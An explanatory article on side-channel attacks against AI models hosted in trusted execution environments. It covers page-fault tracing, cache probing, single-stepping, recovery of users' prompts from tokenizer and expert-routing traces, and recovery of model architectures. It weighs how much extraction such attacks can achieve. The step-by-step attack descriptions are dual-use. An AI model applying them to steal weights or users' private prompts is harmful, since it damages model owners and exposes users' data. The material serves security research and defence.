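# Side-channel attacks on AI models inside trusted execution environments, and whether model extraction repays their cost

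## What trusted execution environments hide and what they leave visible

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. Cloud companies offer TEEs so that customers can process secret data on computers they do not control. An AI developer may also want to use a TEE to run a valuable model in someone else's data centre, or on a customer's premises, without handing over a copy.

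A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides the contents of its memory, but the owner of the machine can still time the program, see which parts of memory it touches and measure how much power the chip draws. A side channel is an observable effect of this kind that reveals something about secret data. What matters to a model's owner is how much of the model these effects reveal and whether an attacker would find extraction worth its cost. The Confidential Computing Consortium also considers the economics of an attack, and aims to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, adopts the Consortium's threat model.

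### Weights and architecture

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are programs that turn numbers into other numbers. A chat assistant converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through a long series of layers and converts the result back into text. Most of the computation inside a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the program multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers and adds up the products.

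Those stored numbers are the weights, which the model learns during training. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, meaning the number of layers and their types, sizes and order. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. One trillion weights take up two terabytes (own arithmetic, assuming two bytes per weight), while a description of the architecture may fit on a page.

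Running a model usually involves a model owner, a user who supplies the data and a service provider who supplies the machine, and none of them wants to have to trust the others. Ordinary encryption alone can't remove the need for trust, because the data and weights must be decrypted for the calculation. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it not mature enough for large models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) restricts where that can happen.

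### How a TEE protects a model

The basic protection is memory encryption. An engine on the processor chip encrypts data sent to the memory modules and decrypts them when they return. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2025) specifies that data inside the chip remain plain text, including data in the caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used values. In its white paper on the SEV-SNP technology, AMD (2020) describes a separate key for each protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). A hardware random number generator produces the key, and software cannot read the key. The hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, gets only encrypted bytes when it reads protected memory.

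Encryption does not stop the hypervisor from overwriting memory or from replacing a new encrypted value with an old one. TEEs therefore add access control. AMD's processors keep a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use, and only the owner can write to the page. A protected virtual machine that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. Intel's TDX also restricts reading. When outside software tries to read protected memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted bytes.

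A model owner also needs to know that the remote machine has a TEE and what runs inside it. Attestation provides proof of both. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor computes a digest of the virtual machine's initial memory, including its layout, and signs a report containing the digest. The signing key depends on both the individual chip and its firmware version, so outdated firmware cannot produce the signature of a newer version.

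The model owner ties the decryption key to that report. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic the release goes as follows:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and architecture and puts the encrypted files in ordinary storage.
2. The service provider starts a TEE with a general-purpose loading program, which contains no secrets of its own.
3. The loader sends an attestation report, together with a temporary public key, to a key management service.
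4. The service checks the report, encrypts the model's decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the key and decrypts the model inside the TEE.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the same sequence, with a "key broker" acting as the key management service. The host has files it cannot read. But from the fifth step until the service stops, the TEE holds and uses the readable weights on hardware that the host operates.

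### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's SGX puts the boundary around a single program, called an enclave, so the owner of the secret has to trust little software beyond the enclave's own code. The operating system stays outside the boundary, although the enclave depends on it to schedule its work, move its memory pages to and from disk and handle interrupts.

A confidential virtual machine, such as one built on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, puts a whole virtual machine inside the boundary, including its operating system. Existing software runs with few or no changes, but any flaws in the operating system and its services are then inside the boundary too. AMD lets the hypervisor manage the translation of the virtual machine's memory addresses and checks the result in hardware, while Intel places a small signed program, the TDX Module, between the hypervisor and the protected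 machine.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. A GPU in confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's H100, receives encrypted data, decrypts it in its own memory and turns off debugging and measuring features that could expose it. NVIDIA pairs these GPUs with a TEE on the main processor. Some systems instead connect an ordinary GPU to a processor's TEE, so data travels between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight" and may be vulnerable to certain side-channel attacks.

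### What the host still controls

The host is the untrusted operating system or hypervisor that schedules the TEE and manages its memory, along with whoever controls that software. It chooses when the protected program runs, for how long and what else runs beside it, and it can refuse to run the program at all. Cloud companies need much of this power to keep customers from taking over the machines they rent, so AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control, for instance through a timer interrupt.

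Memory management lets the host observe which pages of memory a program uses. Programs use virtual addresses, which page tables translate into physical locations. Under SGX and SEV-SNP, the host can withdraw permission for a page and wait for the fault that occurs when the program next touches it. TDX removes the host's control over the page tables, but the host can still ask the TDX Module to block a range of pages, which is necessary for legitimate tasks such as moving a virtual machine to another computer. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, uses these requests to build a page-by-page record of a protected program's activity.

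The host and the TEE also share caches. The host cannot read the protected data in them, but it can often work out from the speed of its own memory accesses whether the program in the TEE has recently used a particular 64-byte cache line. Intel changed the cache hardware to stop untrusted software from attacking TEE memory through a second address for the same location, and it acknowledges that this change also allows a more precise side channel, down to a single cache line.

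Input and output also pass through the host. A confidential virtual machine exchanges data with the outside through unencrypted shared pages, and AMD advises developers to protect the traffic with protocols such as HTTPS. This hides the contents of the messages, but the host can still see their timing and size.

### Side channels in the vendors' threat models

Processor vendors' threat models, which define the attacks a product should withstand, leave defense against most side channels to software developers. Intel states in its SGX development kit documentation that the technology "is not designed to handle side channel attacks" and that enclave developers must provide the protection. AMD also excludes side-channel attacks on the processor's internal data structures, and asks developers of sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, to write it defensively.

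Both companies held to this position in their 2026 responses to the TDXRay research. In its announcement on *TDXRay* (2026), Intel described the attack as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and said that software inside the TEE can mitigate it. In its bulletin on *TDXRay* (2026), AMD classed the techniques as known, documented and out of scope.

A reasonable argument for this division of labour is that the processor cannot tell which of a program's billions of memory accesses depend on a secret, whereas the programmer may know. Cryptographers have long written code whose running time is the same for every key. Hornetz and colleagues object that application developers lack practical, general-purpose tools even to measure such leakage in large programs. Vendors also provide some protection themselves. Intel, for example, built a countermeasure into TDX against single-stepping,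 in which the host interrupts a program after each instruction.

According to its white paper, AMD does not protect against fingerprinting, in which the host identifies the running code from its access patterns or performance counters. AMD reasons that data are typically more sensitive than code, as in a database, where the records matter more than the software version. This exclusion matters more for AI models than for most software. A model's architecture is secret data to its owner, but it shapes the program's behaviour as code does, so it shows up in the signals that AMD leaves exposed.

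TEEs offer limited protection against physical attacks. AMD's design resists an attacker who removes the memory chips to analyse them elsewhere, but not one who attacks the memory bus while the machine runs. Intel claims only partial confidentiality against physical attackers for SGX and TDX, because the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key. Some would want stronger protection for the most dangerous models. RAND's report on securing model weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, requires TEEs that protect against physical attacks at its two highest security levels.

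Documents written for AI companies are less explicit about side channels. NVIDIA lists what its architecture protects and what it does not, and side channels appear on neither list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count protection against side channels among the features of hardware isolation, but they also list side-channel attacks among the "systemic" risks that a system inherits from its components. The processor vendors' statements better support the second description.

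### Three possible outcomes for an attacker

"Stealing a model" can refer to three results of very different value. One is architecture recovery, which gives the attacker the types and sizes of the model's layers but not its weights. The attacker cannot run the model without the weights, but knowing the architecture helps in building an imitation and may reveal design choices of interest to a competitor.

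A functional copy performs the victim's task about as well as the original but has different weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such a copy a substitute model and uses "fidelity" for how closely it matches the original. Attackers usually make the copy by distillation, sending the original many queries and training the copy on the answers. This needs no side channel, although knowing the architecture may give the training a better start.

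An attacker who recovers a model's exact weights and also has its architecture can run the model or train it further without the owner's consent or supervision.

### Why matrix multiplication does not expose the weights

An access pattern is the sequence of memory locations a program touches, not the data stored in them. Page faults and cache timing reveal access patterns. For the central operation of a neural network, the pattern does not depend on the weights.

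Take a layer with four weights, arranged in a 2-by-2 matrix W, and let X be a 2-by-2 matrix of inputs. The program calculates Y = WX. Suppose that it keeps the weights w11, w12, w21 and w22 at memory addresses 100 to 103, the inputs x11, x12, x21 and x22 at 200 to 203, and the outputs at 300 to 303. A straightforward program then works like this:

| Calculation | Addresses read, in order | Address written |
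|---|---|---|
| y11 = w11·x11 + w12·x21 | 100, 200, 101, 202 | 300 |
| y12 = w11·x12 + w12·x22 | 100, 201, 101, 203 | 301 |
| y21 = w21·x11 + w22·x21 | 102, 200, 103, 202 | 302 |
| y22 = w21·x12 + w22·x22 | 102, 201, 103, 203 | 303 |

If the inputs are 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the weights are 3, −1, 0 and 2, the outputs are −1, 1, 8 and 10. If all four weights are 7 instead, the outputs are 35, 49, 35 and 49. The program accesses the same addresses in the same order in both cases. Even the weight of zero makes no difference, because the program reads it and multiplies by it like any other. An observer who sees every address therefore learns nothing about the weights, however many times the program runs.

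The observer learns the sizes of the matrices by counting the different addresses the program accesses. If W has n rows and k columns and X has k rows and m columns, the program accesses nk weight addresses, km input addresses and nm output addresses. Multiplying the weight count by the output count and dividing by the input count gives n². For example, if the program accesses 6 weight addresses, 12 input addresses and 8 output addresses, n² is 4, so n is 2, k is 3 and m is 4. In practice, the observer sees accesses to whole cache lines or pages rather than single addresses. At two bytes per weight, a cache line holds 32 weights and a 4-kilobyte page holds 2,048 (own arithmetic). Fast libraries also process large matrices in blocks, which changes the order of the accesses, but that order depends only on the matrix sizes and the library's settings.

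Other operations read memory addresses that depend on secret data. AMD (2026), in its guidance on timing and power side channels, gives the example of a table lookup in which a secret number selects the entry. If the table starts at address 400 and the secret is 2, the program reads address 402, and anyone who sees the address knows the secret. AMD's safe version reads every entry and uses a mask to keep only the right one, so a lookup in a table of 1,000 entries takes 1,000 reads instead of one.

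A conditional branch leaks in a similar way. In another of AMD's examples, a program goes through the bits of a secret number and adds 5 to a total whenever the bit is 1. The addition runs only for those bits, which reveals which ones they are. The corrected program multiplies 5 by each bit and adds the result every time. This replaces the branch with arithmetic, and matrix multiplication already consists of arithmetic. Intel's *Software Security Guidance Glossary* calls an algorithm data-oblivious if it takes the same path and touches the same memory locations whatever data it receives. Ordinary dense matrix multiplication is data-oblivious without any effort by the programmer.

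This holds only for dense matrix multiplication, because some programs save time by skipping weights that equal zero, and their access pattern shows where the zeros are. A language model also performs lookups outside its matrix multiplications, for example when it splits the user's text into tokens (word fragments). Those lookups depend on the text, so they endanger the user's privacy more than the secrecy of the owner's weights.

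An attacker who wants dense weights therefore needs a channel that responds to the values themselves. A chip's power draw varies with the data it processes, as AMD's guidance explains, and the ciphertext in memory changes when the program writes a new value. The table lists the main channels by the access they require. The last column shows what an attacker could use each channel for in principle, which is often more than anyone has achieved on a large model.

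| Channel | What the attacker observes | Access needed | Outcome it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | How long the service takes to answer | Remote user | Rough architecture recovery |
| Page accesses | Which memory page the program touches next | Host software | Architecture recovery |
| Cache accesses | Which 64-byte lines the program has used | Host software | Architecture recovery; weights only where accesses depend on them |
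| Interrupts and single-stepping | The number and duration of instructions | Host software | Architecture recovery; weights only where instructions or their timing depend on them |
| Encrypted memory | Whether the ciphertext at an address changes or repeats | Host software if the processor lets it read ciphertext; otherwise physical | Architecture recovery; values that have few possibilities |
| Built-in power meters | Power draw, averaged over short intervals | Host software | Architecture recovery; possibly some weights |
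| External power and electromagnetic probes | Fine variations in power draw or emissions | Physical | Architecture recovery; exact weight recovery |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | The size and timing of encrypted transfers | Host software | Architecture recovery |
| Queries and answers (not a side channel) | The model's output | Remote user | Functional copy |

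## Watching which memory pages and cache lines a program touches

The host manages a protected program's memory, so it can make part of that memory unavailable and see whether the program tries to access it. Xu, Cui and Peinado demonstrated this against Intel SGX in 2015 and called it a controlled-channel attack. The method still works on confidential virtual machines, although on Intel's TDX the host has to apply it less directly.

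### The controlled channel

On TDX, where the host has to go through the TDX Module, Hornetz and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. The host blocks a range of pages and clears the processor's stored address translations, so that the program cannot reach a page through an old one.
2. The host resumes the program.
3. The program touches a blocked page. The processor stops it and reports the page's address to the host.
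4. The host logs the address, unblocks that one page and resumes the program.
5. When the program touches a different page, the host logs and unblocks the new page and blocks the earlier one again.

The resulting trace is an ordered list of pages. If a program reads page A twice, then page B, then page A again, the host records A, B, A. It misses the second read because page A is already available, and it does not learn which of the 4,096 bytes on a page the program read. The record is otherwise reliable, since the processor reports each fault and the host does not have to rely on noisy timings.

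Every fault stops the program, so tracing a large region takes time. Hornetz and colleagues start with 2 MB pages to find the region of interest, then have the TDX Module split it into 4 kB pages. *TLBlur*, a paper on a defence for SGX, notes that nearly a decade after the original attack, countermeasures still mostly detected it or depended on impractical annotations and hypothetical hardware.

*T-Time* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds timing measurements to the method on TDX. According to Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis*, the attack measures how long the program stays on a page of code before the next fault, and uses cache techniques to magnify the differences. The researchers demonstrated it on vulnerable software libraries, whose maintainers then issued fixes. On a neural network, the same measurement could show how long each stretch of matrix code runs, which depends on the layer's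 size.

A page trace alone reveals a good deal about a model's architecture. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, which fill 8,192 pages at two bytes per weight (own arithmetic, as are the paragraph's other figures). A layer with 8,192 inputs and 2,048 outputs fills the same number of pages. To tell the two apart, the host has to look at the inputs, which for a single token take up two pages in the first case and four in the second. Such small counts are easy to get wrong, because other data may share those pages. The gap is wider in cache lines, where the same inputs take up 128 and 256.

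### Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload

Cache attacks locate memory accesses more precisely than page attacks, since a page contains 64 cache lines. Each line can go only into a small group of places in the cache, called a set, and many addresses must share each set.

In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker fills a cache set with its own data, waits while the victim runs, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means that something has pushed the data out, so the victim has probably used an address belonging to that set. The attacker needs access to the same cache but not to the victim's memory, which is why *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique as applicable to AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm's equivalent. Its weakness is that accesses to other addresses in the same set, including those by unrelated programs, produce the same signal.

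Flush+Reload is more precise, but it requires the attacker and victim to share memory, such as a single copy of a software library that the operating system gives to both. The attacker removes one line of the library from the cache, waits, and reads the line again. If the read is fast, the victim used that exact line during the wait.

TEEs prevent this sharing for private memory. If the host loads the same library, it gets its own copy at a different physical address, and it learns nothing about the TEE's copy by timing its own. The host also cannot read the TEE's copy directly. Flush+Reload therefore fails in its ordinary form, although Hornetz and colleagues found a way to recover its precision on TDX.

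### Layer sizes from the loops of matrix multiplication

A library that multiplies large matrices in blocks runs nested loops over them, and the number of passes depends on the matrix sizes. If the blocks have 256 rows and the loop over rows runs 16 times, the matrix has between 3,841 and 4,096 rows (own example). A shorter final pass narrows the range, and the other loops reveal the other dimensions in the same way. Each layer's output must also fit the next layer's input, which rules out more combinations of dimensions.

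Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas used this idea in *Cache Telepathy* (2020). They watched the library's code through the cache, counted passes through its loops and worked out possible dimensions for the layers of image-recognition networks. This gave them a short list of possible architectures, but not the weights. Hornetz and colleagues cite a later attack of this type, *DeepCache* (2024), which also exploits the way programs adapt their calculations to the cache.

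Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same structure in a language model. In *MoEcho*, they monitored the caches of an AMD processor while it ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 16.4 billion parameters. At the start and end of each layer, the program runs varied preparatory code, which fills more of the instruction cache than the short multiplication loop does. These peaks in cache use marked the layer boundaries, and the attackers missed only about 2% of the starting points. Activity in a second cache differed between matrices of different shapes, because the library chose different block sizes for them. The experiment ran outside a TEE, and the attacker's program shared a processor core with the victim.

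Newer server processors make such attacks harder from a different core. Each core has small private caches, and all cores share a larger last-level cache. If the shared cache is inclusive, it must hold a copy of everything in the private caches, so an attacker who evicts a line from the shared cache also removes it from the victim's private cache. The victim then has to fetch the line again through the shared cache, where the attacker can detect it. The non-inclusive caches in newer processors don't have this requirement, so the victim may keep using its private copy without the attacker detecting it.

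A non-inclusive cache protects better against another cloud customer than against the host. Zhang and colleagues got around the one on AMD's processors by changing processor settings that restrict the last-level cache. They could then watch 64 cache sets at once, with results they describe as noise-free. A host can also interrupt the victim, run its measuring code on the victim's core, and inspect the private cache directly.

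Zhang and colleagues tested private database queries, statistics on data from personal devices and customer-written functions, but not language models. They also built a covert channel, in which code inside the confidential virtual machine deliberately signals to the host through its memory accesses, and it carried at least 497 kilobits per second. At that rate, a program planted inside the TEE would need about a year to send a trillion two-byte weights (own arithmetic, assuming one uninterrupted channel). This estimate doesn't apply to ordinary programs, which don't encode their weights in their memory accesses.

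### TDXRay's four measurements

*TDXRay*, which Hornetz and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, gives the fullest account of what a host can see on TDX. They tested three generations of Intel server processors: Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. The paper introduces four basic measurements, which it calls primitives.

SEPTrace is the controlled channel described above. The other three observe single cache lines and rely on physical aliases, which are second addresses for the same memory with a different encryption key. Reading through an alias does not reveal the data to the host, but it takes longer if the protected program has the line in its cache, because the processor must first remove the program's copy.

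Load+Probe times this read. On Granite Rapids, the host waited about 350 clock cycles for a line the program had not touched, over 150 cycles more for one it had read, and longer still for one it had written. Unlike Prime+Probe, the method distinguishes the target from other lines in the same set.

TSX-Probe works without a clock by using Intel's TSX feature, which lets software group memory accesses into a transaction that the processor cancels if something interferes. The host reads a cache line inside a transaction, and the processor cancels the transaction if the protected program has that line in the same core's first-level cache. MWAIT-Probe uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until a chosen memory location is accessed. The host chooses a location in protected memory, and the core wakes when the program accesses it.

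The researchers compared the cache measurements on a standard test for cache attacks, an old implementation of the AES cipher whose table lookups depend on the secret key.

| Measurement | Resolution | Works from another core | Success in the AES test | Encryptions observed per input value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | 4 kB or 2 MB | Yes | Not tested separately | – |
| Load+Probe, with a clock | 64 bytes | Yes | 99.4% | 2,000 |
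| TSX-Probe | 64 bytes | No | 100% | 100 |
| MWAIT-Probe | 64 bytes | Yes | 97.7% | 5,000 |

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) write on their public website that all four primitives recover the secret key. The experiment in their paper recovered only part of the key's first byte, and it assumed that the attacker already knew where the table was.

The TDXRay tool combines page faults with cache measurements. The host lets the program use a target page but blocks a second page that it expects the program to need soon afterwards. When the program stops at the second page, the host checks which of the 64 lines on the target page are in the cache. This produces a trace at cache-line resolution without single-stepping. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) did achieve single-stepping on TDX, at one step every 3.7 milliseconds.

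### How tokenization gives away a prompt

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and looks up each token's number. Hornetz and colleagues attacked the tokenizer in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models. This tokenizer keeps its vocabulary in a hash map, a table divided into numbered buckets. A public formula turns each piece of text into a bucket number, and the tokenizer checks the entries in that bucket until it finds a match.

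In the paper's example, the first entry in bucket 2,813 is "PAINT" and the second is "Hello". To look up "Hello", the tokenizer reads the first entry, finds no match, reads the second and stops. An observer who knows where the entries are can identify the word from where the search ended.

The host must first find the entries in the virtual machine's memory. Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens occupies 2,175 pages. The layout within each page is predictable from the program, so locating one token per page is enough. The attacker sends the service a prompt that repeats a chosen token about ten times, a second that repeats it twice as often, and a third that repeats a different token. The page with the chosen token is accessed about twice as often for the second prompt as for the first, and not at all for the third. Usually about three pages fit this pattern, and the order of the accesses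 identifies the right one.

Locating the pages took about ten seconds per page, or roughly six hours in total, and was nearly perfectly accurate. The attacker has to do it only once, because the layout normally stays the same until the program restarts. The researchers also describe a way to test 50 tokens at a time, which would cut the number of prompts from about 4,000 to about 120.

After that, the host needs only one trace per prompt. The tokenizer touches a particular page after every lookup, which lets the host tell where one search ends and the next begins. If the cache lines at the end of a search could belong to either of two entries, the host rules out any entry from the wrong bucket. If both are in the right bucket, it picks the one nearer the start of the page, which is usually correct.

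The tokenizer tries different ways of splitting the text, so it also looks up many fragments that don't end up in the final token sequence. The raw trace contains these fragments along with the prompt. Hornetz and colleagues gave the trace to another language model, GPT-5 nano, and told it to isolate the prompt.

The test of the attack used 500 questions from a public dataset and the small one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Similarity in the table is based on how many characters must be changed to turn the recovered text into the original.

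| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Prompts with less than 50% similarity | 26 | 14 |
| Average time to tokenize under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

These figures may overstate the attack's success, since a language model can guess missing words in an ordinary question. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a privacy attack by how much it improves on what the attacker could guess beforehand. A second experiment by Hornetz and colleagues comes closer to that standard. They had the victim process 500 invented customer profiles and counted only secrets that appeared word for word in the raw output, without help from a language model. They recovered the Social Security number in 90.8% of cases with Llama 3.2 and 99.8% with Gemma 3. For complete credit card details, which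 an attacker couldn't guess from context, the rates were 79.2% and 93.6%.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The prompt experiments ran only on Granite Rapids, in a virtual machine with one processor core and a fixed clock speed, and the accuracy tests assumed that the six-hour search had already succeeded. The attacker also has to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually easy because companies often build private models from public ones and keep the tokenizer. The attack would not work directly on a vocabulary that the owner had created from scratch and kept secret.

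The experiment ran the whole model on the CPU. Moving the model to a GPU would not stop the attack, since tokenization normally stays on the CPU. An oblivious tokenizer would stop the attack by making all lookups appear identical.

The host recovers the user's text without obtaining the model's weights or needing to know them. The text may still have some value to someone who wants a functional copy of the model, because distillation requires prompts and answers. Hornetz and colleagues expect answers to leak in a similar way when the program turns tokens back into text, but they did not test this. A host could usually collect the same kind of data by using the service as a customer. With the side channel, it would avoid the fees and the owner's checks for suspicious queries.

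### Embedding lookups

The tokenizer assigns each token a number, which the model uses to select a row from a large table. The row, called an embedding, is the list of numbers that represents the token. Anyone who sees which row the program reads can therefore identify the token.

*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the leak inside an SGX enclave. The program looked up a row in a table of 256 entries, as a recommendation system might for an item a customer had bought. An attacker on another core used a variant of Prime+Probe and saw a longer delay for the cache set belonging to row 2, the row the program had looked up. The demonstration was modest, because the researchers gave the attacker the table's physical address, monitored only 25 cache sets and averaged ten measurements for each point.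 The abstract on Google's research page for TDXRay also mentions embedding lookups in Llama, but the experiment in the paper covers only tokenization.

Page faults alone may be enough to identify the tokens a large language model processes. Umar and colleagues give typical embedding sizes of 768 to 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a row of 2,048 numbers is as large as a memory page (own arithmetic). If rows are at least that large, the pages the program touches almost identify the token, so the host does not need to observe the cache. This applies when the main processor performs the lookup, but if the embedding table is on a GPU, the host cannot observe the lookup through the main processor's pages and caches.

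The rows are weights, but seeing that the program read row 9,259 does not reveal the numbers in it. However, Umar and colleagues mention earlier attacks that inferred parameter values from the memory accesses of models that skip some calculations to save time.

### Expert routing

Many large models now use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts in each such layer and uses six per token. The selection depends on the text, so the pattern of memory accesses does too.

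Ding and colleagues measured this pattern on an ordinary processor. They moved the first page of each expert from memory to disk, let the model produce one token and timed how long each page took to read. A quick read meant the model had used that expert and brought its page back into memory. They adapted the method from Flush+Reload. The original technique would not have worked because an expert is larger than the cache, so only the last one used would have left a clear trace. They identified 99.2% of the active experts correctly.

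The attack as built needs memory shared with the victim, which a TEE forbids. The host of a TEE can more simply block one page of each expert and wait for the page faults, which should give it the same list.

How much text an observer can learn from the list depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing its answer. When the model reads a prompt, the program groups the tokens by expert, so the observer sees only how many tokens each expert received. For medical records that followed a known template, these counts were enough to identify the illness among 116 possibilities in 99.8% of cases, against less than 1% by chance. For short free-form descriptions the rate was 56.5%, even when the researchers took the routing directly from the software instead of measuring it. When the model writes its answer, it processes one token at a time, so the observer gets a separate list for each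 token. Ding and colleagues recovered 92.8% of the answer tokens from these lists. They had to train their decoder on similar text first, and the rate fell to between 68% and 86% when the training text came from a different field.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied the decoding step by itself. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and selects four of 32 experts in each. With 35,960 possible selections, one layer can reveal at most about 15 bits of information, and all 24 at most about 363. Because the router prefers some combinations, the researchers put the upper limit lower, at 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits (own arithmetic), which leaves plenty of room for errors and for overlap between layers.

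Researchers trained a decoder to identify tokens from a model's expert selections, using 100 million tokens of web text. It identified 63.1% of tokens when it treated each one separately, and a decoder that considered sequences of 32 tokens identified 91.2%. Random errors in the selections reduced accuracy but did not eliminate the leak. However, the researchers gave the decoder the selections for every token and layer instead of measuring them through a side channel. A model processes the tokens of a prompt in groups, which hides the selections for individual tokens, so the result applies more readily to answers than to prompts.

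An attacker trying to steal the model can learn part of its architecture from routing, namely how many experts it has and how many it uses at once. Routing also gives partial information about the router's weights, because each selection shows that some experts scored higher than others. To turn these comparisons into weights, the attacker would need to know the router's inputs, which depend on all the layers before it. The experts consist of ordinary matrix multiplications, so page and cache accesses do not expose their weights.

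## Timing instructions and interrupting a program step by step

The host can see from page faults when a program moves to a different page, but not how much work the program does there. A loop that fits on one page of code and reads one page of data causes the same faults whether it runs five times or five thousand. The host can count the passes by single-stepping the program, which means interrupting it after every instruction. Researchers have used single-stepping to recover model architectures, some of a neural network's weights and entire decision trees, all from small models.

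### How single-stepping works

A program in a TEE cannot refuse the timer interrupts with which the host regains control of the processor. SGX-Step, an open-source tool that Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx released in 2017, uses the timer to stop an enclave after each instruction. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used it in their attack on a neural network. It works as follows:

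1. The host clears a marker in the page table, the "accessed" bit, for the page of code that the enclave is running.
2. The host sets the timer to a very short interval and resumes the enclave.
3. The interrupt arrives during the enclave's next instruction. The processor completes that instruction, leaves the enclave and returns control to the host.
4. The host checks the accessed bit, which the processor sets when it uses the page. If the bit is set, one instruction has run. If not, the interrupt came too early and the host discards the step.
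5. The host notes which pages the instruction used and how long the step took, then starts again.

SGX-Step sets the timer slightly too short to reduce the risk that two instructions run between interrupts and are counted as one. An interrupt may then arrive before any instruction has completed, but this empty step does no harm because the host can detect it.

The trace shows how many instructions the program ran on each page, and in what order it visited the pages. The counts provide much of the detail that page tracking alone misses. If two functions share a page, the host can still tell them apart when one runs 17 instructions there and the other runs 40.

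The host can also time each instruction. A processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so a slow instruction makes the step longer. Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx demonstrated this in the 2018 *Nemesis* attack. According to the abstract of *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX* (Black Hat Europe, 2024), a host can also use single-stepping to analyse the power each instruction draws.

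### How far the countermeasures have held

TDX's countermeasure tests for signs of single-stepping and switches on a prevention mode when it finds them, according to Wilke's doctoral dissertation. In this mode, the TDX Module lets the protected virtual machine run a random number of instructions after an interrupt, according to *Obelix* (2025), a paper on a software defence against side channels. The host no longer knows how many instructions each of its steps covers.

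Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth defeated both parts in *TDXdown* (2024). A flaw in the test for switching on prevention mode let them keep that mode off and single-step the virtual machine reliably. They could not use the accessed bit to identify empty steps on TDX, so they watched the instruction cache instead.

The second attack in *TDXdown*, called StumbleStepping, worked even in prevention mode. The TDX Module re-enters the virtual machine for each instruction it lets through, and each re-entry leaves a trace in the cache. The host can count these traces to determine how many instructions have run. This gives less detail than true single-stepping, but it was enough for an attack on wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library.

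Intel responded with version 1.5.06 of the TDX Module, which *TDXploit* acknowledges stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time. The same paper broke the improved version in 2025. It also showed that timing an instruction that removes data from the cache reveals the virtual machine's memory accesses, without needing shared memory. The timing alone recovered an AES encryption key from 8,986 encryptions. Combined with single-stepping, it needed only a single trace to recover the secret used to generate one-time login codes. Google's review of TDX 1.5 classes the countermeasures as defence in depth, meaning an extra obstacle that a system's security should not depend on.

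On SGX, Intel offers AEX-Notify, which informs the enclave of an interrupt and lets it run a short routine before its program continues. The routine loads the pages the program is about to use, so the next instruction runs too fast for the host to time its interrupt to follow exactly one instruction. *AEX-NStep* (2025) reports that the researchers who broke TDX's countermeasure considered this design a better model for TDX. But *AEX-NStep* also presents two attacks that count an enclave's instructions with AEX-Notify switched on. They use probabilities over many observations, so the host does not need to stop the enclave after exactly one instruction each time.

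AMD's SEV-SNP is also vulnerable to single-stepping, and Wilke has published software that does this. According to *Obelix*, nobody had proposed a countermeasure for AMD's technology when the paper came out in September 2025.

A model owner therefore cannot rely on any of these TEEs to keep a determined host from counting instructions. The countermeasures do hinder the attack, mainly by making each trace slower to collect or noisier. How much that helps depends on what an attacker can learn from the trace.

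### From instruction timings to an architecture

Park, Kong and colleagues recovered model architectures from SGX enclaves by timing every instruction. They presented their paper, *DNN Latency Sequencing*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

A single timing reveals little, because most instructions take only a few clock cycles and many different ones take equally long. A long sequence is more distinctive. Code that multiplies matrices runs different instructions from code that picks the largest of four numbers, and the timings differ accordingly. Park and colleagues work from the timings to the architecture in three stages:

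1. **Functions.** A neural network, which the attacker has trained on timings from other models, labels each instruction with the library function it probably belongs to. Merging repeated labels leaves a short list of functions in the order they ran.
2. **Basic blocks.** A basic block is a stretch of instructions without a branch. The attacker knows from the library's code which blocks can follow which, and a statistical model finds the permitted sequence that best fits the timings.
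3. **Layers.** The attacker looks up which type of layer calls which functions, and counts repeated blocks to find the layer's size.

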